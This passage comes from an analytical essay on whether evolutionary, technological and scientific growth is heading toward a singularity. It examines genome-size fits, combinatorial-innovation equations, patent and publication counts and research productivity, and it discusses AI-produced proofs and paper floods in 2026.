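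Markov, Anisimov and Korotayev report in *Relationship Between Genome Size and Organismal Complexity* that, among models with two constants, an exponential fitted the genome data better than a hyperbola. With three constants, a double exponential fitted best, raising R² from 0.914 to 0.979. Its doubling time falls from about 2.5 billion years at the origin of life to about 100 million years today. This fit is the best evidence of acceleration in the genome data, but a double exponential has no date at which it becomes infinite.

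Over the last 500 million years, however, the individual points show that growth was fastest around the Cambrian and has been much slower since. Minimal genome size grew fivefold between the first chordates and the first vertebrates, in about 35 million years by the dates in the list, which is a doubling every 15 million years. Markov and colleagues explain this jump mainly by two whole-genome duplications. From the first four-legged animals to the first primates, the average doubling time was about 250 million years.

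*Complication of Animal Genomes in the Course of the Evolution Slowed Down*, a reply to Markov and colleagues, fits an S-curve to the same nine genomes, with an R² of 0.972 for the genome sizes and 0.994 for their logarithms. Its model divides the history of life into four phases with different growth constants, so a good fit to nine points isn't surprising. If the nine genomes fit both an accelerating and a slowing curve this well, they aren't enough to show which is right.

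### Can complexity rise without a drive towards it?

Even if maximum complexity has really risen, evolution may not favour complexity. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that life started near a lower limit, since nothing much simpler than the simplest cell can live on its own. From there, lineages had room to vary only towards greater complexity. Gould compared this to a drunk who staggers at random between a wall and a gutter. The drunk has no preference for the gutter, but he always ends up there because the wall stops him on the other side.

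In such a passive trend, the most complex organism becomes more complex while most life stays simple, as bacteria have. In a driven trend, something pushes lineages upwards, such as natural selection or Sharov's proposed feedbacks. (One of these is that a gene which improves the copying of DNA makes it easier to keep every other gene.)

The biologist Daniel McShea worked out how to tell the two apart. If a trend is driven, the minimum should usually rise along with the maximum. Increases should also outnumber decreases in lineages far above the lower limit, where change is possible in either direction. In a 1993 study, he compared the backbones of ancestral and descendant mammals and found nearly equal numbers of increases and decreases. This suggests a passive trend, but only for one part of the body in one class of animals.

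The genome graphs can't provide this test because they include only the groups whose genomes grew the most. Sharov also assumed that the earliest cells had genomes as small as the smallest living ones, so he didn't measure the minimum. The evidence on losses leans towards a passive trend, since Markov and colleagues note that the genomes of cells without a nucleus have shrunk more often than they have grown. Sharov replies that limits such as inaccurate DNA copying kept some groups from following a driven trend. This could be true, but it makes a driven trend harder to test, because a limit can explain any lineage whose genome doesn't grow.

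A passive trend can even produce Sharov's straight line. Suppose the logarithm of each lineage's complexity drifts up or down at random, with variance σ² per unit of time. Among M roughly independent lineages, the highest value after time t is then about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2t\ln M}$$

above the starting point. If M stays constant, the record rises ever more slowly. But if the number of lineages grows exponentially, as M = e^(gt), the expression becomes σ√(2g)·t, which rises steadily. Maximum complexity would then grow exponentially without any feedback between genes, simply because more lineages take part in the search.

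### One curve from cells to computers?

No biological measure covers the whole range from cells to computers. Functional genomes differ little between fish and mammals, and Sharov and Gordon find no difference at all between mice and humans. To continue the story, they change what they measure:

| Measure | Doubling time |
|---|---:|
| Functional genome | 376 million years |
| Brain size in humans and their relatives | 3.2 million years |
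| Number of Chinese characters | 825 years |
| Patents | about 25 years |
| Scientific publications, 1900–1960 | 15 years |

Most of the table's apparent acceleration comes from differences between rows, since each row describes growth with a constant doubling time. There is no standard conversion between Chinese characters and grams of brain. The doubling times also depend on the choice of measure. Measuring the brain by surface area instead of volume would make its doubling time 50% longer, assuming its shape stayed the same. Such choices can't account for the hundredfold difference in doubling time between genomes and brains, but they make it meaningless to fit one equation through all the rows.

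Sharov and Gordon don't think the trend leads to a singularity. They estimate that the complexity of civilisation doubles about every 20 years and expect that rate to stay roughly stable. They warn against forecasting from a single technology such as computing, which may grow at a different rate from civilisation as a whole. Their 2013 claim that computing would be less revolutionary from then on now looks wrong, but the rows of the table still aren't comparable.

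Biological and cultural evolution also seem to need separate mechanisms. Animals don't normally pass on learned information genetically, whereas societies copy each other's inventions and change themselves on purpose. Grinin and colleagues themselves hold that each phase of evolution adds new mechanisms alongside the old ones. They call the feedback between genera and communities a "rather imperfect" analogue of collective learning, the build-up of shared knowledge that drives their models of human population.

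Two separate mechanisms could each produce a hyperbola, but there would be no reason for their singular dates to match. In the equation dN/dt = N²/C, the time left before N becomes infinite is C/N, which depends on the strength of the feedback and the present size of whatever is growing. This time is 37 million years for marine genera, while for human population in 1960 it was 67 years. For a single hyperbola to fit both, the feedback in cultural growth would need to be just strong enough to keep the singular date set by biological growth.

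## How could new ideas make growth run to infinity?

New ideas could make growth run to infinity if people make them by combining older ones, because each new idea can then be used to make many more. This process is called combinatorial innovation. For example, someone with a wheel and a sledge can build a cart, which other people can then use in further inventions. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one such step away from what already exists.

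### The adjacent possible equation

Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, turn this idea into an equation for a stock of items, which may be tools, patents, molecules or species:

$$M_{t+1}=(1-\mu)M_t+\sum_{i=2}^{M_t}\alpha_i\binom{M_t}{i}.$$

Here M_t is the number of items at step t, and μ is the share of them that disappears at each step. The term in large brackets is the number of ways to choose i items from the stock, and α_i is the share of those combinations that succeed. According to a companion paper, *Biocosmology* (2022), α_i gets smaller as combinations get larger because larger combinations are presumably harder to find and test.

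In the extreme case, every combination succeeds and nothing disappears. Two items, A and B, have one combination, AB, which brings the total to three. Those three form three pairs and one triple, which brings the total to seven. Seven items form 120 combinations, for a total of 127, and the next step gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The equation counts some items repeatedly, since the second step creates AB again. Without duplicates, the totals are 2, 3, 6, 59 and then about 6 × 10¹⁷, so removing them hardly slows the growth.

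If few combinations succeed, the explosion comes after a long quiet period. Cortês and colleagues counted the steps until a stock of two items grew past ten billion:

| Combinations that succeed | Items lost per step | Steps until the explosion |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | None | 85 |
| 0.01% | None | 7,800 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 94 |
| 1% | 0.4999% | 686 |
| 1% | 1% | Never |

The explosion is abrupt because each new item at least doubles the number of possible combinations. The next item therefore takes at most half as long, and the one after that at most a quarter as long. If the first new item takes 100 steps, all the later ones together should take at most another 100.

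Unless the stock dies out, losing a fixed share of items doesn't prevent the explosion, because losses grow in proportion to the stock while the number of combinations roughly doubles with every item. In the table, the stock dies out at loss rates above 0.5% and explodes at rates even slightly below that. Making large combinations harder doesn't prevent it either. The explosion takes 144 steps when each extra ingredient makes success 100 times less likely, and 1,392 steps when each makes success 1,000 times less likely.

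In another version, single items can also give rise to new ones, as when someone improves a design without borrowing from any other. The stock then grows exponentially at first. In one example, this lasts for about 200 steps before the stock explodes, with essentially no earlier sign in the curve. Moravec's model, in which people and computers both add to knowledge, has the same property.

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) use the long quiet period to explain the Industrial Revolution. In their model, people have combined and modified goods in the same way for at least 200,000 years, and this process was certain to produce a sudden takeoff eventually. This might explain why a takeoff happened at all, but not why it happened in Britain in the 18th century. The theory's timing is also hard to test, because the length of the quiet period depends on the success rate, which nobody can measure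 independently.

### From combinations to a hyperbola

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, connect this equation to the milestone curves. They assume that no items disappear and that a combination of i items has the weight αⁱ, with α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, for instance, pairs get a weight of 0.25 and triples 0.125. They also include single items, so the sum starts at i = 1. By the binomial theorem it is then

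$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha^i\binom{M}{i}=(1+\alpha)^M-1.$$

For a large stock, the −1 hardly matters. If the time steps become infinitely short, the equation turns into

$$\frac{dM}{dt}=v\,e^{bM},\qquad b=\ln(1+\alpha),$$

where M is now the number of milestones so far and v sets the time scale. This has the same form as Moravec's V = exp(W).

The milestone rate r is dM/dt. To see how it changes, differentiate the equation once more:

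$$\frac{dr}{dt}=b\,v\,e^{bM}\,\frac{dM}{dt}=b\,r^2.$$

The percentage growth rate of r is thus proportional to r itself, which is hyperbolic growth, and the solution is

$$r=\frac{1}{b\,(t^*-t)}.$$

This is Korotayev's curve with β = 1 and C = 1/b, so combinatorial innovation could explain the shape of the milestone curves, which Korotayev had only fitted to the dates.

Bellina and colleagues fitted b to both lists and used it to calculate α, which was 0.670 ± 0.012 for the canonical milestones and 0.837 ± 0.004 for Panov's biospheric revolutions. They interpret α as the share of combinations that succeed, and think a similar process may underlie both lists because the values are similar.

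These values fit the lists less well than the small errors suggest. In the equation, the time left until t* shrinks by a factor of 1 + α from one milestone to the next, so it should shrink by 1.67 in the canonical list and 1.84 in Panov's. The actual factors are about 2.1 and 2.67, and the difference compounds over a long list. With the fitted values of v and b, the gap after the 26th canonical milestone should be about 16,000 years, but in the list it is 45 years. The mismatch arises because the fit treats the milestone rate as constant during each gap, while in the equation it keeps rising. Bellina and colleagues acknowledge that the continuous equation can be inaccurate over long gaps.

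To reproduce the real factors, α would have to be about 1.1 for the canonical milestones and 1.67 for Panov's list. But an α above 1 means that large combinations succeed more often than small ones, which contradicts the model's assumption. Like Korotayev's C, α also depends on how finely an author divides history. Dividing it twice as finely would lower the canonical α to about 0.45, so we can't learn much about how evolution works from α.

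### Does the singularity come from the approximation?

Bellina and colleagues warn that their model has a singularity only when they replace separate steps with continuous time. In the step-by-step version, every sum has a finite number of terms, so M is finite after any number of steps. They argue that real systems are also discrete, so the date of the singularity gives little information about when growth must slow down.

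As an illustration, they forecast the next canonical milestones one at a time. Their continuous fit becomes infinite in about 2058, but the step-by-step forecast continues past that date, with the next milestone in 2045 and the one after it in 2065.

However, this example only postpones the singularity. Each gap in the forecast is about two thirds as long as the one before: 45 years, then 30, 20, 13 and so on. Continuing the series gives infinitely many milestones before about 2103. The argument for finite growth requires steps that can't become shorter than some fixed length, but the steps here are the gaps, which keep shrinking.

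With fixed steps, the stock stays finite, but it can grow from two items to 10³⁸ in four steps. It would then run out of atoms to make things from almost as soon as a stock that becomes infinite. The warning that the exact date has no special meaning is correct, but the step-by-step equation must also stop describing the real world at some point.

The new fits also weaken the case for a common date. Korotayev had found 2029 and 2027 for the two lists. Bellina and colleagues get 2058 ± 18 and 2016 ± 3, which are 42 years apart, although the lists are nearly the same. They attribute the change mainly to the fitting method.

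### Why population needs a different model

Bellina and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to treat the hyperbolas in the milestone curves and von Foerster's population equation as results of the same process, though the match between them greatly impressed Korotayev. In the milestone model, combinations of every size count, and they produce a hyperbola for the *rate* of milestones, whereas the population hyperbola describes the number of people.

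Combinations of every size would make population grow far too fast, so they use only pairs. N people form about N²/2 pairs, which gives

$$\frac{dN}{dt}=cN^2,$$

where c is a constant. This is the plain hyperbolic law. Two equations with different mechanisms can therefore both produce hyperbolas, and the shape alone can't show that they share a cause.

Their explanation for the pairs is less convincing. They say that births come from pairs of people, but people don't have children with every possible partner. If a population doubles, the number of couples roughly doubles too, while the number of possible pairs quadruples. Counting pairs who can exchange ideas would make more sense, and is closer to von Foerster's argument about coalitions. The fit to population data from 1000 to 2020 also overestimates recent growth. It predicts an increase of about 120 million people a year, but the actual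 increase from 2020 to 2023 averaged about 75 million.

### What do patents show?

Patents are a more direct test of combinatorial innovation, because the US patent office labels each invention with codes for the technologies it uses. Bellina and colleagues compared the number of patents with the number of distinct codes from 1800 to 2020. Patents grew especially fast until about 1860, then exponentially at a slower rate. Bellina and colleagues suggested in an earlier version of the paper that the early phase was faster than exponential, but described both phases as exponential in the published version. Either way, the growth rate fell after 1860, whereas a single hyperbola would have required it to rise.

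The number of technology codes rose roughly in a straight line until 1980. Bellina and colleagues therefore use the codes as a clock. If C is the number of codes and P the number of patents, their model is approximately

$$\frac{dP}{dC}=e^{bC}.$$

Patents then grow exponentially with the number of codes, and also with time as long as the number of codes grows linearly. At the 2020 total of 160,586 codes, the fit gives about 821 new patents for each new code.

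This model has no singularity, even though patents come from combinations, because new patents don't add to the stock of codes in the equation. If the supply of ingredients grows at a steady pace, combining them produces exponential growth. Growth can become infinite only if the products become ingredients themselves and speed up the arrival of further ones. The patent data support the idea that inventors combine technologies, but not the feedback that would lead to a singularity.

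Fitting only recent decades can still produce a singularity. In *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014) fitted a hyperbola to the last part of the US patent series and got a singularity date of 2027. In the same data, they found exponential growth during the Industrial Revolution and slower-than-exponential growth for much of the period after it. They admitted that deciding which part of the series to use is "far from simple". The 2027 date doesn't appear in the version they published two years later.

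### Ideas that go out of date

That version, Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016), in *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, asks instead what happens if old inventions gradually stop being useful as ingredients. Let N be the number of inventions so far and k the number that go into each new one. If the usefulness of old inventions falls slowly, as a power γ of their age, growth follows

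$$\frac{dN}{dt}\propto N^{k(1-\gamma)}.$$

Under the finite-time test, growth reaches a singularity only if k(1 − γ) is greater than 1. If inventors combine two inventions at a time (k = 2), γ must be below one half. Growth is exponential when γ is exactly one half, and slower than exponential when γ is larger.

If usefulness instead falls exponentially, there is never a singularity. In one example from Solé and colleagues, an invention becomes half as useful each time about 350,000 newer ones appear. The combined usefulness of all inventions then never exceeds that of 500,000 new ones. Growth looks hyperbolic at first but later settles to a constant number of new inventions a year. Solé and colleagues call the ever-growing set of obsolete inventions a "black hole".

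This seems to contradict Cortês and colleagues, who found that losing items doesn't prevent an explosion. But the two models measure age differently. Cortês and colleagues remove a fixed share of items in each time step, so invention can outpace the losses. Solé and colleagues measure an invention's age by the number of newer ones, so ideas go out of date faster when people invent faster. Ageing reliably stops the explosion only if it keeps pace with invention.

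Some technologies probably become obsolete while others don't. Few engineers still design with vacuum tubes, but the wheel and calculus have remained useful through many later inventions. A small core of ideas that never age could sustain the feedback between old and new ideas. Solé and colleagues didn't try to reproduce the patent data with their published model, so it shows how explosive growth could fail, but not that it has failed.

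### Too many ideas to test

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, gives a different reason why growth might stay finite. He argues that combinations of ideas will always be abundant, so the ultimate limit is people's ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones. Thomas Edison, for example, had to try thousands of materials before he found a good filament for the light bulb.

An essay on innovation research, *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, illustrates this with 100 ideas. If 1% of their 4,950 possible pairs produce a new idea, people gain 49 ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 untried pairs, and the process repeats. There are 1.6 million untried pairs in the sixth round and 153 million in the seventh. If each test cost $1 million, the entire US economy of 2020, at $21 trillion, could pay for 21 million tests a year. That would cover every pair in the sixth round but only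 about 14% of those in the seventh.

Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, show mathematically how the combinations then stop mattering. Let H be the number of new combinations, Y the output of the economy and s the share of output that goes to research. Each combination gets sY/H of research money, and π(sY/H) is the chance that it succeeds. When H is huge, each combination gets very little money, and its chance of success is roughly proportional to the amount. Therefore

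$$\text{new ideas}=H\,\pi\!\left(\frac{sY}{H}\right)\approx H\cdot\pi'(0)\,\frac{sY}{H}=\pi'(0)\,sY,$$

where π′(0) is the number of successes per dollar when spending is spread this thinly. H cancels out. Twice as many combinations produce no more new ideas, but twice as much research money produces twice as many. If output in turn grows in proportion to ideas, the result is exponential growth.

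Tsur and Zemel also treat research spending as a choice. An economy with enough capital still ends up growing at a constant rate if the return on research is high enough. A poorer one may stagnate because research never becomes worthwhile, even with plenty of untested combinations.

Weitzman's limit depends on the cost of a useful idea staying roughly the same. Growth can stop if combining ideas becomes harder as they accumulate, and the singularity can return if it becomes easier. For example, if every doubling of the stock of ideas cut the cost of finding another by 7%, growth would follow x^1.1 instead of x, and that would produce a singularity.

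*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 2021) avoids explosive growth without limiting the number of combinations. In its model, ideas differ in quality, and only an idea better than the best existing one counts as progress. Suppose the chance that a random combination has a quality above x is e^(−x). The best of n combinations then has a quality of about ln n. With M ingredients there are about 2^M combinations, so the best has a quality of about 0.69M. Quality therefore rises only in proportion to the number of ingredients, and if that number grows exponentially, so does quality.

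This result holds only if people can sort through all the combinations using almost no resources. If examining each one took significant resources, progress would slow, because the number people must examine to find an improvement grows faster than any exponentially growing supply of resources.

Better search, including search by AI, could help. The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl doubt that AI can overcome the problem permanently, according to the psychohistory essay. Just 266 ideas have about 10⁸⁰ combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no machine could go through them all. But inventors have never needed to. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that useless combinations mostly don't occur to an inventor. A machine that recognised promising combinations as reliably could make ideas much easier to find while searching only a tiny fraction of the combinations.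 Whether growth accelerates therefore depends less on how many combinations exist than on whether useful ones become harder or easier to find as knowledge grows.

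## Is knowledge growing ever faster?

Knowledge does not seem to have grown ever faster over the past two centuries, at least not in the way a singularity requires. The number of scientific papers has grown roughly exponentially, with no lasting rise in the percentage rate, and each advance has taken more research effort. But knowledge has no unit, so researchers count proxies for it, and these can diverge. One discovery may take hundreds of papers, many papers contain no discovery, and a correct result may be useless. In 2026 AI made these differences much larger, because it can now produce papers and proofs that no person has yet understood.

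### Rescher's law

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in *Epistemetrics*, sets out a "law of logarithmic returns", under which knowledge K grows only as the logarithm of the amount of information I. If going from one million papers to two million adds one unit of knowledge, the next unit takes another two million papers and the one after that takes four million. When information grows exponentially, at a rate g, the result is steady progress:

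$$K=c\ln I,\qquad I=I_0e^{gt}\quad\Rightarrow\quad K=c\ln I_0+cgt.$$

Rescher first proposed the law in 1978. Cotton-Barratt points out in a post on returns to research that Rescher derived it from the observed pace of progress. The law therefore can't serve as separate evidence that progress is linear. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* tests the law on new data from 19th-century mathematics and physics, and confirms it except in the early phases of the two disciplines. The law's exact form matters because if knowledge grew with the square root of information instead of the logarithm, it would grow exponentially, at half the rate of information, instead of linearly.

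Even a logarithm doesn't remove a singularity. If information grows hyperbolically, as C/(t* − t), Rescher's law gives

$$\frac{dK}{dt}=\frac{c}{t^*-t},$$

which is the curve that Korotayev fitted to the milestone rate. So exponential growth in the literature would mean a constant flow of discoveries, while hyperbolic growth would mean a flow that becomes infinite at t*.

### How fast does the literature grow?

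Derek de Solla Price, a pioneer in measuring science, argued in the 1950s and 1960s that science grows exponentially: "the bigger a thing is, the faster it grows". "Faster" here means more papers added each year, not a higher percentage rate, so Price's law has no singularity. He also expected the growth to level off, and *Publication growth in science* describes his 1963 model as a logistic curve.

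Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined four databases to follow the total number of publications from the 17th century to 2018. On average it grew by 4.10% a year, which means a doubling every 17.3 years. A single exponential fitted the total better than a single logistic curve, but a chain of exponentials with different rates fitted far better than either. These are the four long periods:

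| Period | Annual growth | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 |

The literature's growth rate rose, fell and rose again, and it was higher during the Industrial Revolution than after 1952. If the literature had followed a simple hyperbola, its growth rate would have doubled every time the literature doubled. The literature grew more than 400-fold between the middle of the second period and the middle of the fourth, so the rate would have risen from 5.62% to more than 2,000%.

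The case for acceleration is strongest if we leave out the 19th century and compare only the first period with the last. Between those periods, the growth rate rose about 1.8-fold while the literature grew more than 15,000-fold. In the growth law x^(1+e), these figures give an e of about 0.06, which would put the singularity more than three centuries away. The levelling off that Price predicted hadn't happened by 2018 either.

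An earlier study, *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann and Mutz, 2014), reached a very different result. It found three phases since the mid-1600s, with the growth rate starting at less than 1% a year and tripling from each phase to the next. But it reconstructed the older literature from the works that modern papers cite. Scientists mostly cite recent work, and this method misses old papers that are no longer cited, so early output looks smaller than it was. The same bias could produce the milestone pattern. The later study counts old publications directly, though its databases also become less complete further back.

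The growth seems to come from more people writing papers, not from each person writing more. Bornmann and colleagues cite Fanelli and Larivière, who studied over 40,000 scientists and found that, after adjusting for co-authorship, individuals publish no more than they did a century ago, and mostly somewhat less. This is hard to reconcile with models in which a larger stock of knowledge makes each researcher more productive, unless papers have become more valuable.

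### Can citations measure knowledge?

In *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the knowledge in 213 million publications instead of counting them. Their index is based on the network of citations between papers. It measures how much less information is needed to pick out a paper once the structure of the network is known, so it is higher when citations create more order. The index grew almost linearly from 1800 to 2020, while the number of publications grew exponentially. An index for 7.6 million US patents also grew almost linearly.

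Much of this apparent confirmation of Rescher follows from how the index is defined. The index is one entropy minus another, and the first can't exceed the logarithm of the number of papers, which is about 28 bits for 213 million, so the index can't either. If the number of papers grows exponentially, this ceiling grows linearly, and the index can't grow faster than that in the long run, whatever the papers contain. In Physics World's *Knowledge grows step-by-step despite the exponential growth of papers, finds study* (2024), the network scientist Xiangyi Meng, who was not involved in the study, called the linear result "surprising" and said that growth slightly faster than linear was more likely.

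Kang and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't depend on citations, the time from a mathematical conjecture to its proof. They found no significant change in this time across 61 conjectures proved since 1960. This is weak evidence of steady progress, because a burst of progress could solve many very old problems and so raise the average. *Growth Rates of Knowledge* (2022) uses the growth of Wikipedia and finds a rapid early phase followed by nearly linear growth. The early phase probably reflects editors writing down centuries of existing knowledge more than new discoveries.

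Another citation measure, the CD index, scores how disruptive a paper is. The score is highest if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, and lowest if they always cite both. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in 2023 that the average score had fallen for decades, in both papers and patents. Critics, including Vincent Holst and colleagues, replied that missing data caused much of the fall. If a database lacks an old paper's reference list, it can't show later papers citing those references, so the old paper automatically gets the top score. Reference lists have also grown longer, which lowers scores because later papers are more likely to cite at least one of a paper's references. Park and colleagues dispute that such problems explain the decline. Even if they are right, the average could have fallen because ordinary papers multiplied while the number of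 disruptive ones stayed the same.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared progress with the effort behind it. Their best-known case is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers.

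In a 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the percentage growth that one researcher produces. It fell in nearly every field they examined. The next table shows some of their results.

| Field | Period | Change in research productivity per year | β |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 |
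| Wheat yields (seeds and crop protection) | 1969–2009 | −3.3% | 3.7 |
| Cotton yields (seeds and crop protection) | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | −0.9 |

The last column shows how quickly progress makes further progress harder. With A for the level of technology and S for the number of researchers, the equation is

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\alpha S\,A^{1-\beta}.$$

If S is constant and β is above zero, the exponent is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential and there is no singularity. For growth to become infinite, better technology would have to increase research effort. If S rises in proportion to A^φ, the exponent is 1 + φ − β, and by the finite-time test there is a singularity only if φ is greater than β.

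Faster-than-exponential growth would require each doubling of chip density to raise research effort by more than 15%, and each doubling of US economic productivity to raise it more than tenfold. In the chip industry, effort did rise by about 15% per doubling, just enough to keep growth exponential. AI that does research could change φ, because better technology would then supply researchers directly. So evidence that ideas are getting harder to find doesn't rule out a singularity, but it shows how strong the feedback would have to be.

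Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the working paper, objects to using constant exponential growth as the baseline. After 25 doublings, the next one takes chips from 32 million to 64 million times their original density, so it is not surprising that this takes more people than the first doubling did. If we count transistors instead of percentage growth, each researcher in 2014 added well over 100,000 times as many to a chip as a researcher in 1971. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title. But constant exponential growth is the right baseline for assessing a singularity, which requires growth faster than exponential.

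### Did innovation peak in 1873?

The physicist Jonathan Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, made the much stronger claim that technology was nearing an economic limit. He took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from a history of science and technology and divided the number per year by world population. A bell-shaped curve fitted to the result peaks in 1873, and US patents per head peaked in 1916. Huebner estimated that technology had reached 85% of its limit by 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038.

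The decline is in innovations *per person*. *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), a New Scientist report reposted by Arthur Magazine, gives the rate at the time as seven innovations a year per billion people. That is about 45 a year worldwide, roughly twice the total in 1873, when the per-person rate peaked and the population was about a fifth as large. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, accordingly describes Huebner's argument as being about a falling share of innovators in the population.

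The limit is also largely an assumption. A bell curve must fall to zero, so fitting one guarantees a ceiling on technology, and the data only determine where that ceiling is. The patents don't follow the curve well. They fell to half their peak rate by 1985 but were back at 75% of it by 1999, according to Reason (2005). Reason lists Kurzweil and the futurist John Smart among Huebner's opponents.

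Smart replied that innovation increasingly happens inside machines, where people don't notice or count it. A modern chip does contain many improvements that no history book will list. But this reply could explain away any decline in innovation unless someone measures what the machines do. Bloom and colleagues did this for chips and found that steady improvement took much more effort over time.

Huebner's figures are more useful as a test of feedback. He reasoned that, without a limit, each person should become more inventive as the stock of technology grows. His list shows people becoming less inventive in the 20th century, even though historians' lists tend to favour recent events. This counts against models in which people become ever more inventive, but it doesn't show that technology is near its limit.

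### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded a brain research institute, argued in 2011 that Kurzweil's singularity wasn't near. His main reason was a "complexity brake": the more scientists understand about a system such as the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, he thought human-level AI was unlikely by 2045, whether researchers tried to understand the brain in detail, duplicate it or build something equivalent from scratch. AI Impacts objects that he gave no measure of how fast either brain science or AI was progressing. Without one, slow progress and a long way to go don't show that a goal is out of reach by a given date.

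Kurzweil replied in the same magazine, MIT Technology Review, that Allen had overestimated the complexity of the brain. He argued that the brain's design has to fit into the genome, about 50 million bytes after compression, so most of the brain must consist of repeated patterns. This limits the size of the initial design, but not the work needed to understand what it does. A short program can behave in ways that take years to understand, and a brain also learns most of what it knows.

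The productivity data support Allen's claim that research gets harder, but also Kurzweil's claim that results keep improving. Chip research became much harder, yet chips kept improving at nearly the same rate because companies hired more researchers. This kind of complexity brake slows progress only if research effort stops growing. Kang and colleagues say their findings also support a complexity brake, but their index has a logarithmic ceiling, so it would show one whether or not it existed.

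Allen was most clearly wrong about the third route, building an equivalent of the brain from scratch through AI research. He thought researchers were far from doing this and that the complexity brake would hold them back as well. AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, even though neuroscientists still cannot explain in detail how the brain does such things. Kurzweil had also expected the software to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain.

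### What do paper counts measure in 2026?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by anyone. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, could not read its proof without AI help. In November, Anthropic released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof on 23 November that VP and VNP are different. Whether they differ is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem.

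These advances would barely change the usual measures of knowledge growth, or would make growth look slower. Each proof adds only one paper to the count. Bernhard Riemann posed the original hypothesis in 1859, so among conjectures its proof would be recorded as taking 167 years. Citation measures may also become less reliable, since Moshkovitz found many of the citations in the Unique Games paper irrelevant and confusing.

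Paper counts rose for a different reason. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, despite a new limit of five per author. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the STOC committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. It now requires a video of an author explaining the work.

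The new papers vary in quality. The computer scientist Uriel Feige (2026) writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that work done almost entirely by AI increasingly matches the quality of papers at the major theory conferences. But the chairs of a workshop on the inner workings of AI models report in *An analysis of AI generated content* that they often read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed. Submissions to their workshop had more than doubled in seven months. At the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a large machine learning conference, about 20% of submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. Even after the organisers rejected a quarter of these outright, the rest were accepted at only about half the usual rate.

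ICLR's submissions also show how misleading a good fit can be. The STOC committee gives them as 12,000 for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. These three numbers lie exactly on a hyperbola:

$$\text{submissions}=\frac{30{,}000}{2027.5-t}.$$

The fitted curve becomes infinite in the middle of 2027, but that is no reason to expect knowledge of machine learning to do the same. The counts are rounded, any three points are easy to fit, and the change was mainly that papers became easier to write.

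Paper counts had problems before AI. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, complains that young researchers were already splitting their work into the smallest publishable pieces because departments count papers. Still, if output per scientist barely changed for a century, the number of papers roughly tracked the number of researchers. AI breaks that link, so paper counts from 2026 onwards don't belong on the same curve as earlier ones, and a sudden rise in their growth rate would not by itself be evidence of a singularity.

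Some theorists want universities to consider at most three of a job candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and to examine how well the candidate understands them. This may help with hiring, but it doesn't give historians of science a new unit for measuring the growth of knowledge. The number of famous problems solved is harder to inflate than the number of papers, because mathematicians chose the problems before anyone knew who or what would solve them. By that measure, progress in mathematics sped up sharply in 2026. But the supply of old famous problems is limited, and people will have to choose new ones. The mathematician Mark Braverman argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026) that a hard proof used to show that a result mattered, and that mathematicians must now decide this for themselves. If they revise what counts as important whenever proofs become easier to produce,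 no count of important results will measure growth consistently over time.

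## Does economic history point to a singularity?

Economic history shows that growth has sped up enormously, but not that it is heading for a singularity. A hyperbola describes world population well only from about 1500 to the 1960s. Estimates for the several thousand years before that look more like steady exponential growth. A better reason to take explosive growth seriously is that economists have described a simple mechanism that would produce it, and AI might restart that mechanism.

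### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that inventing something takes the same resources however many people use it. A plough design that helps ten farmers can help ten million. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

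The economist Michael Kremer combines this with Thomas Malthus's assumption that better technology makes people more numerous, not richer. Let A be the level of technology, p the population and α a number between 0 and 1. With a fixed amount of land, output Y and income per person y are

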